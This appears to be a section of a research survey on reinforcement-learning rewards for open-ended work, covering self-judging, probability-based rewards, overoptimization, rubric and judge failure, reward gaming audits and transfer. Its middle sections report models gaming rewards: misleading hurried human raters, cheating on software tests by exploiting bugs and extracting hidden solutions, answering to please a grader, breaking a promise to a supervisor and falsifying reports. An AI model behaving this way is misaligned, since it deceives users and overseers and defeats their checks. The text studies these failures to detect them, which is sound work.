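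*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also describes a model that both writes and judges, in this case mathematical proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. The judge looks for faults in a proof, but it might correctly give a bad proof a low score while citing a fault that isn't there. DeepSeek therefore added "meta-verification", a second check on whether the faults are real. It also rewarded the model for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs before finishing them. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computing power to check each one and trained the judge further on the results, without new human labels.

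*Step 3.5 Flash* describes a similar safeguard. When its judge prefers the right answer for a bad reason, a second model reduces the judge's training reward. Over 200 steps, this improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. Checking the judge's stated reasons can remove faults it invented, but helps less with faults it missed.

DeepSeek measured its gains on competition mathematics, where people outside the training process can grade proofs by the usual standards. Self-judging is therefore most practical where a developer has some reliable labels to keep the judge accurate and an independent test to detect drift.

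### Reference answers without a judge

The methods so far need a judge to read every attempt. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a method called VeriFree that uses the policy's own probabilities instead. The policy writes only its reasoning. The training program then adds the reference answer and calculates how probable the policy would have found it:

reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

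This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question, the reasoning and the earlier answer tokens. If the reference is "42", a line of reasoning that makes it 80% probable gets a reward of 0.8, and one that makes it 10% probable gets 0.1. VeriFree also trains the policy to produce the reference answer, giving more weight to examples where the reasoning made it probable.

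The reward of 0.8 is the chance that the policy would have matched the reference exactly if it had written its own answer after the same reasoning. VeriFree therefore gives the same reward, on average, as exact matching, but without the randomness of sampling a single answer.

Long answers score very low because the token probabilities multiply. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73, but a 50-token answer gets only 0.005. *RLPR* (2025) notes that this kind of method had been limited to answers of fewer than seven tokens. *RLPR* averages the token probabilities instead, so the 50-token answer would still get 0.9. If one of its tokens had a probability of 0.01, the average would fall only to 0.88.

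JEPO, another method from 2025, uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The policy could reach an answer through many different lines of reasoning, so the overall probability of the answer is an average over all of them. JEPO maximizes a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability:

log P(answer | question) ≥ average over reasoning of log P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose two lines of reasoning are equally likely and give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The overall probability is 0.5, with a natural logarithm of −0.69. The average of the two logarithms is −1.20, which is lower, as the formula requires. The bound is easy to estimate from a few attempts, and raising it favors reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. Because of the logarithm, an increase from 0.01 to 0.1 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1, so the policy still gets a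 useful signal when the reference answer is very unlikely.

All three methods have trouble when a good answer is worded differently from the reference. For the question about opportunity cost, the reference answer is "the value of the best alternative given up". One attempt might reason soundly towards "what you lose by not taking your second choice", after which the model might give the exact reference a probability of only 0.02. Another attempt might repeat the phrase "best alternative" in a confused argument and raise that probability to 0.3. In a group of these two, the sound attempt would get an advantage of −1 and the confused one +1.

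Averaging over tokens reduces this problem, but good and bad reasoning can then get nearly the same average, because many tokens in a long reference answer are predictable regardless of the reasoning. For example, after "the best alternative given", the word "up" is almost certain.

VeriFree reportedly matched or beat training with a model as verifier. The tests included multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so the gains were measured against an answer key. JEPO's evidence on mathematical proofs was that the reference proofs became more probable. This is close to what the method trains for and doesn't show that the policy's own proofs were correct. These methods take little compute and need no judge, but they work best for questions with short answers that people would word similarly.

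### Choosing for the review, the brief and the strategy

A rubric is the most natural choice for the literature review. An expert could read the saved papers once and list the findings, disagreements and gaps that any good review should cover. A judge could then apply that list to thousands of attempts. The probability of a reference review would be a poor reward, because two excellent reviews may share hardly any sentences.

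The developer could score the legal brief with both a rubric and pairwise comparison. Lawyers can list the precedents and objections a brief must address, but persuasiveness is easier to compare than to score. As the medical example showed, a weighted average could let good writing make up for a missing precedent, so the developer might give zero to any draft that leaves out an essential one. Lawyers who didn't help write the rubric should grade the final test, because a model judge used in training may give high scores to the same habits it rewarded then.

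A developer could easily write a rubric or set up a judge to score every attempt at the business strategy. Experienced managers could list things a plan should consider, such as costs and competitors. But no reference answer exists, because nobody knows which strategy would have worked best for that company. The reward would measure how well a plan is presented and whether it covers the expected points, and the policy could keep improving on both without getting better at choosing strategies that succeed.

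## Finding out whether a model is gaming its reward

Reward can rise during training whether a policy is getting better at its task or only at earning reward. To tell which is happening, a developer needs a second measure of quality that is not used in training, and has to check whether it improves as reward rises.

### When measured reward and true quality separate

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an influential early measurement of this kind. Having people judge the policy repeatedly would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was labeled better, and the team trained smaller reward models to predict those labels. They then trained a policy against one of the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model too.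 The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score since training began, and d measures how far training has moved the policy. d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer the policy now gives has become, then averaging over those answers. If every answer had become 1,000 times more probable, the KL divergence would be 6.9 and d would be 2.6. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4.

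| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is 4.5 in this example, and falls back to zero at 2.7 times that distance. In the experiments, α was nearly the same for every reward model, but larger reward models had a smaller β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example would raise the peak gain to 2.24 and move the peak to d = 6.4.

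Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed errors wouldn't produce the fall, which suggests that the reward model's errors had a pattern that training could exploit. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy stopped the policy sooner but didn't improve quality at any given distance, although the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

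How far a developer can safely train also depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for M comparisons and a KL divergence of K:

achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Once K passes roughly log M, more training adds nothing and risks overoptimization. More data helps slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula fit closely when the team tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Neither study measured human judgement directly, so a developer can't use the curves to predict where the peak will be in a real training run. To find it, the developer has to score the run's own attempts a second time.

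### Judge failure and rubric failure

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. One model judged the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the policy's answers at regular checkpoints, but their scores never entered the reward.

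This arrangement separates failures of the judge from failures of the rubric. If the panel applies the same rubric and rejects an answer the training judge accepted, the judge has failed. If good judges agree that an answer satisfies the rubric but prefer a different answer when judging without it, the rubric has failed.

To measure judge failure, the team took the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit, every 25 training steps, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This measures what the policy is currently learning and excludes mistakes the judge made from the start. The team compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

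| Training judge | Subject | New credit that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score leveled off. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in rejected credit on the medical questions, so the problem wasn't limited to small models. On HealthBench, the set of health conversations with physicians' criteria, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7%. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the policy, but stopping at step 200 would have preserved more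 of the gain.

The panel can also be wrong. When the team compared the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. So some of the 15–28% of credit that the panel rejected under the strong judge may have been deserved. This is less of a problem for the weak judge's results, because the panel's errors probably wouldn't cause such a steep rise during training.

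The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. The bicarbonate question from the previous section can illustrate them, with invented answers:

- **Part of a criterion (36%).** The criterion asks for about 150 mEq over four hours, and the judge accepts an answer that gives the dose but no time period.
- **Something left unsaid (35%).** The criterion asks for the risk of correcting too fast, and the judge accepts "monitor the patient closely" as if it stated the risk.
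- **The right topic (29%).** The judge accepts a general discussion of bicarbonate doses that never recommends the right one.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and barely changed during training. A developer can therefore look for the same few kinds of error throughout a run, and remove some of them by splitting compound criteria before training starts.

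Another remedy is to narrow the judge's task. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) does this for questions about images. Where a criterion has a definite value, such as a time or a number, a model only extracts that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The model isn't given the target, so it can't copy in a value that the answer left out. In the team's audits, this reduced the number of bad answers that earned credit.

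To look for rubric failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
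| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to including particular content, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length. Longer answers satisfied more criteria but also made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, since the team didn't test whether the decline would disappear with rebalanced rubrics.

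Using the strong judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical questions, and the fall on science questions was smaller still. But in all four runs, judges without a rubric preferred the original model overall. Their instructions listed conciseness as a quality and included counting false claims, which may have exaggerated the preference. No people made the comparison, but the three judges agreed on the direction, and a fall of nearly three points in conciseness is hard to explain by the wording of the instructions.

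This also affects how to read the HealthBench gains in earlier studies of rubric training. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's criteria rewards answers for what they include. On its questions, the trained policy's score rose from 21% to 31%, but judges who weren't given the criteria rated its answers slightly worse overall than the original policy's. When a benchmark shares the training rubric's bias, a higher score can show that the policy learned to satisfy rubrics, but the benchmark can miss the same faults the training rubric missed.

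### Whether training teaches models to mislead people

An obvious safeguard is to have people check the answers. This works only if they can still recognize a bad answer after training has made the policy better at winning approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they could.

The policies answered questions about long stories and wrote short programs. A reward model trained on human judgements scored the story answers. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the checks people made in a pilot study. The team then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results. The judges had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and they didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

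Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three setups, while correctness barely changed. Training with a reward model built for the task raised the share of wrong answers that readers approved from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 points. The trained policies invented evidence for wrong answers to the story questions. Their programs were harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests the students wrote.

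*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on the research commentary site ICLR Blogposts, disputes that the original study's training was ordinary RLHF. According to the post, the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred, which it estimates made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize one because it never saw the story. This left training with little to reward besides persuasive writing.

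They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, giving both the policy and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup, so the result also depended on the model or the prompt.

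The two sides disagree about what counts as realistic. Wen and colleagues replied that real raters also lack the time to check long texts, so a reward model without the story is a fair imitation of them. That is a reasonable description of some rating work, but the 2024 paper presented its setup as a standard one and didn't mention the cuts. The ICLR Blogposts re-examination is also limited, since it covered only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems, and nobody has rerun that training with the problems intact.

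Despite the dispute, a narrower finding holds. When the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training can make wrong answers more convincing, and people in a hurry will approve more of them. The experiments don't show how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. However often it happens, human auditors need the source material and enough time to use it.

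### Models that act on what the grader rewards

An agent that can run commands may be able to attack the grading process directly instead of persuading a grader. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

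Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had caught and disclosed the misbehavior, which was fairly overt. But the safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. It may have detected tests less often, or detected them without saying so.

Cheating is a behavior, and a model can do it out of habit without any idea of a grader, for example if it has learned to skip difficult tests. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader will reward. An unfinished version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, showed this tendency clearly. A user asked it for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered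 4.

Such cases are hard to count from behavior alone, because a model that optimizes for its grade and one that tries to do the job well act alike whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. Stating the belief in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, since a capable model may recognize a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a trap and followed the user.

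The team instead trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy of a model read that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite style. A second copy read the reverse. The documents described only preferences and never showed an AI acting on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives the measure as a subtraction:

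grader gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate when the other party wants it

The second party is necessary because a helpful model might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. When the user's and the grader's preferences conflict, the model can't serve the user by following the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. Gaps that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

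A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

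In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that honesty was rewarded. A test in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

Good behavior isn't enough to rule out reward-seeking. Someone who tested only the copy with the 9% figure would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. Training can't distinguish a reward-seeking policy from an honest one either. If a grader rewards honesty, an honest attempt is reinforced equally whether the policy pursues honesty or the grader's approval. The two policies would behave differently only when the grader was absent or mistaken, or started to reward something else.

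Reading the model's reasoning helps, but it misses some cases. On tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Anthropic used a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The o3 and Opus rates aren't comparable, because the o3 tests were meant to provoke the behavior and a model can be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness.

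The method passed two checks. When the team trained a model to favor a particular party, the method mostly identified that party, although it did poorly with a model trained to please users. It also found a larger gap in two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests; in one, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The growth during training, however, was observed in one run of one model on mostly short programming tasks. The study shows that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it does not measure the rate of reward-seeking in finished models that have had safety training.

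### An audit checklist

A developer can combine these methods into a routine. It starts before training, when the developer sets aside questions that the policy will never train on and saves the untrained policy's answers to them.

1. **Separate judges.** At regular checkpoints, have models from other families score the policy's answers with the training rubric. Count the newly credited criteria that they reject, and keep their scores out of the reward.
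2. **Comparison without the rubric.** Show judges an original answer and a trained one in random order, and ask which is better.
3. **Blind human audit.** Give experts the same pairs, without saying which is which, along with the sources and enough time. Include some answers already known to be wrong, from before and after training, to measure how often the experts are fooled.
4. **Top-scored attempts.** Read the highest-scoring attempts in full, including any commands the policy ran, because training reinforces these most. Read a random sample as well, since the top attempts can't show how common a fault is. If 60 random attempts contain no gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.
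5. **Changed beliefs.** If the model can be trained further, compare two copies with opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Overoptimization | The separate judges' score peaks and falls while the training reward keeps rising |
| Judge failure | Separate judges with the same rubric reject a growing share of new credit |
| Rubric failure | Judges prefer the trained policy with the rubric and the original without it |
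| Misled raters | People approve more of the answers known to be wrong |
| Attacks on the grader | Top-scored attempts read grading files, change tests or contain hidden solutions |
| Reward-seeking | Behavior follows the grader's supposed wishes when they conflict with the user's or developer's |

The remedy depends on which sign of gaming appears. If the model is overoptimized, the developer can return to the checkpoint where the separate judges' score peaked. A failing judge should be replaced or given an easier task, and a failing rubric should have criteria added for what an answer should avoid. But a developer who keeps revising the reward until the separate judges approve is also optimizing against those judges, though more slowly. The last audit before release should therefore use questions and people that were not part of earlier audits.

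## Testing whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work

Most intellectual work is more like writing a legal brief or a business strategy than solving a mathematics problem, so developers can't train on it with a clean reward. They can still hope for carry-over (also called transfer), which is improvement on tasks that a model never trained on. Researchers can measure carry-over, but none of the studies described here meets every condition of a sound test.

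### Designing the test

The developer trains the policy on tasks whose answers a program can check, then tests it on open-ended tasks. The open-ended tasks must not influence training, including decisions such as when to stop. The developer also needs to hold out some checkable problems, because the policy may have memorized the ones it trained on.

The developer then trains a second copy of the starting model as a control, using the same amount of compute but rewarding only the format of its answers. A pretrained model often does badly on chat tests because it doesn't yet respond like an assistant, and many kinds of training can fix this. The control shows how much of the gain comes just from learning to respond like an assistant. Finally, experts judge the open-ended answers in the same kind of blind audit used to help detect reward gaming.

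Carry-over is then a ratio, with each gain measured against the control:

carry-over = gain on held-out tasks ÷ gain on trained tasks

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Control | Trained on checkable tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics and programming problems solved | 42% | 62% | 20 points |
| Literature reviews that experts accept | 32% | 36% | 4 points |

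Carry-over here is 4/20 = 0.2. A value of 0 would mean that the training didn't help with literature reviews, and a negative value would mean that it made them worse. Experts would have to read about 1,100 reviews from each model to clearly distinguish a gain as small as 4 points from chance, although comparing reviews of the same papers in pairs could reduce this number.

The ratio between the gains on checkable and open-ended tasks is meaningful only if both are measured in comparable units. Ten points on an easy test may represent less progress than two on a hard one. A developer can avoid this problem by training a third copy of the model directly on open-ended tasks and calculating what share of its gain on those tasks the copy trained on checkable tasks achieved.

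*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) proposed the Transferability Index, which is positive if a model's gains in mathematics extend to another domain and negative if the model gets worse there. Some of the mathematics-trained models the paper examined scored positive and others negative.

### From mathematics to conversation

Bhaskar and colleagues tested several math-trained models on chat and creative writing. One was SimpleRL-Zoo, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers to math problems. The table compares it with other versions of Qwen2.5-7B. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, and the other scores run from 0 to 100.

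| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat | 13.4 | 48.4 | 50.7 |
| The same, with reasoning before each answer | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| The developer's own assistant | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |

Bhaskar and colleagues found that SimpleRL-Zoo did much worse than the developer's assistant on WildBench, and concluded that skills from checkable domains don't naturally transfer to general tasks. But SimpleRL-Zoo did much better than the pretrained model on all three tests, so the conclusion depends on the baseline. Without a control trained only on format, nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from learning to answer at all.

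To fix this, they kept the long reasoning of RLVR but replaced the answer check with a reward model. The policy reasons before answering an ordinary request, and the reward model scores only the answer. They trained six pairs of models this way with GRPO on about 7,500 real requests, and the models in each pair differed only in whether they reasoned first. In every pair, the reasoning model scored higher, by an average of 3.3 to 8.2 points across three chat benchmarks.

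This shows that reasoning can help with open-ended requests when training rewards it there, but not that gains on checkable tasks carry over to them. The reasoning models also wrote more text, so the comparison didn't hold computing power fixed. Language models judged the chat tests. While scores on those tests rose, the best model's score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, fell from 75.6% before any of this training to 57.1%. The team attributed the drop to the reward model, which couldn't reliably tell whether an answer followed instructions such as "do not use commas".

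Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to a proper carry-over test. They trained Qwen3-4B several times with the same algorithm, number of prompts (5,000) and number of update rounds (60), and changed only the choice of prompts and the reward. One set of prompts consisted of mixed-subject questions with known answers, mostly from science and engineering.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (chat) |
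|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with an answer check produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that training directly on chat did, and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the shares were 43% and 59%. This comparison is more informative than dividing the smaller model's AlpacaEval gain from mathematics training (25.6 points) by its MATH-500 gain (8.2 points). That ratio is 3.1, which mostly reflects how low the model started on AlpacaEval.

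These shares are substantial, but the first part of the gain may be the easiest to get. Chat training with only 1,000 prompts and 15 rounds of updates reached 34.8 on AlpacaEval, more than mathematics training reached with five times as many prompts. More checkable data also didn't seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same model on 230,000 checkable questions, scored 30.3.

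Yin and colleagues also trained the model to imitate 5,000 written mathematics solutions, which left its AlpacaEval score at 5.2. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore didn't come just from seeing more mathematics. But they didn't run a control with a format-only reward, and all the judges were language models. A second judge gave much lower scores but also preferred the chat-trained model, by 21.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval.

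Training on one task can also make a model worse at others, especially when there is little training data. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a small set of programming problems lowered a model's mathematics score by 13.8%, and that training on history questions lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by 8.5%.

### Across answer formats and programming tasks

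A narrower test is whether gains on one kind of checkable answer carry over to another. Besides training a judge, Aggarwal and colleagues built the Principia Collection, about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are mathematical objects such as equations, matrices and sets. They trained four models on it for at most 1,000 steps, the same limit they set for the datasets they compared it with. They then tested the models on problems of this kind and also on numerical and multiple-choice questions.

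Principia training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 11.3% to 29.7% on new problems of the trained kind, from 12.5% to 22.7% on AIME 2024, and from 18.1% to 43.6% on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. The last gain probably reflects more usable answers rather than better reasoning. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so a model that scores 18.1% must often be failing to give a usable answer. With different test settings, Yin and colleagues measured the same model at 43.4% without the Principia training, nearly the same as its score after training.

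A second experiment is less affected by this problem because it compares trained models with each other. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote problems on the same subjects with three kinds of answer and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each kind.

| Answers in training | New mathematical-object problems | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical objects | 29.7% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
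| Numbers | 27.3% | 43.5% | 27.0% |
| Multiple choice | 25.0% | 29.3% | 17.7% |

Training on questions with numerical answers worked nearly as well for questions about mathematical objects as training on those questions directly. The model trained on multiple-choice questions did worst on every test, including the multiple-choice one. One likely reason is that a lucky guess earns the full reward. Models also use the options as clues. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 69.3% on a set of mathematics and engineering questions with the options and 55.6% without them. Questions that make the policy produce its own answer are therefore a better choice for developers who want gains to carry over.

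In programming, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training the Kimi K2.7 Code model on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model improved by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points on six outside benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 20 programs that take hours to build, it went from one success to five, using agent software it had never trained with. The training tasks and reward favored the habits that changed, which suggests that gains carry over between tasks that call for the same habits.

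*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found a similar dependence on strategy in an artificial setting where models solved equations about functions that transform text strings. Training on functions that give every output exactly one possible input improved performance on held-out equations with several solutions, even though these training tasks looked less like the test than others did. How similar two tasks look therefore doesn't reliably predict whether gains on one will carry over to the other.

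All of these tests had answers that a program or a model with an answer key could check. The results show that skills can carry over to a different format or different software, but not that they carry over to work with no agreed answer.

### New abilities or better odds

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes a model more likely to give answers that the base model (the model before RLVR) could already reach. If RLVR adds no abilities even in mathematics, any carry-over to other work must come from the model making better use of what it learned in pretraining.

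They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead when each model had 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems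 solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. They also found that the base model could solve nearly all the problems the trained model could. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve, because the stronger model supplied methods it lacked.

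One reply is that the total number of problems solved can fall even as the model learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found individual problems that the base model had failed 256 times but the trained model could solve. The trained model also stopped solving some problems the base model could solve, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When training updated the model only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

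A base model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts may still be able to solve it. A model with a 0.2% success rate would fail all 256 about 60% of the time. Some problems would therefore appear "newly solvable" if researchers sampled the base model again, and a careful study would use that second sample as its control.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a starker case, in which a model that reads images had to solve mazes. The base model never solved mazes of five or more steps with at least two turns, even with 512 attempts. After RLVR, the model solved about 10% of two-turn mazes and could handle lengths of about six steps, up from two.

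*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it gets all 20 right in about 1 attempt in 27,000, and pass@256 is below 1%. If its accuracy on each step rises to 90%, the success rate becomes 12% and pass@256 nearly 100%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were practically impossible before.

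The amount of training may matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that a model first concentrates on solutions it is already likely to produce, which can narrow its range of solutions, and that further training may widen that range. The policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives it guidance on problems it never solves.

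Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's reach if the model would eventually solve it given unlimited attempts. But a language model usually gives every possible text some tiny probability, so by that standard almost any problem with a written answer is within reach from the start. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on numbers of attempts that are practical to run. The evidence at those numbers is mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reports that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during training and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta still concluded that the model already had the knowledge, since it could solve nearly every problem at the start if given enough attempts.

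A high pass@256 is much less useful for open-ended work than for mathematics, because a program can pick the one correct number out of 256 attempts, but somebody would have to read 256 legal briefs to find the good one. Making a good first attempt more likely would help the client even if the base model could have written the same brief once in 256 tries. The dispute therefore matters more for whether RLVR can take models beyond what pretraining taught them than for whether it makes them more useful.

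### The cost of reinforcement learning and a possible lower plateau

Carry-over also matters because training on every kind of work separately would take a lot of computing power. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning yields little improvement per unit of computing power. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much for thinking while answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training.

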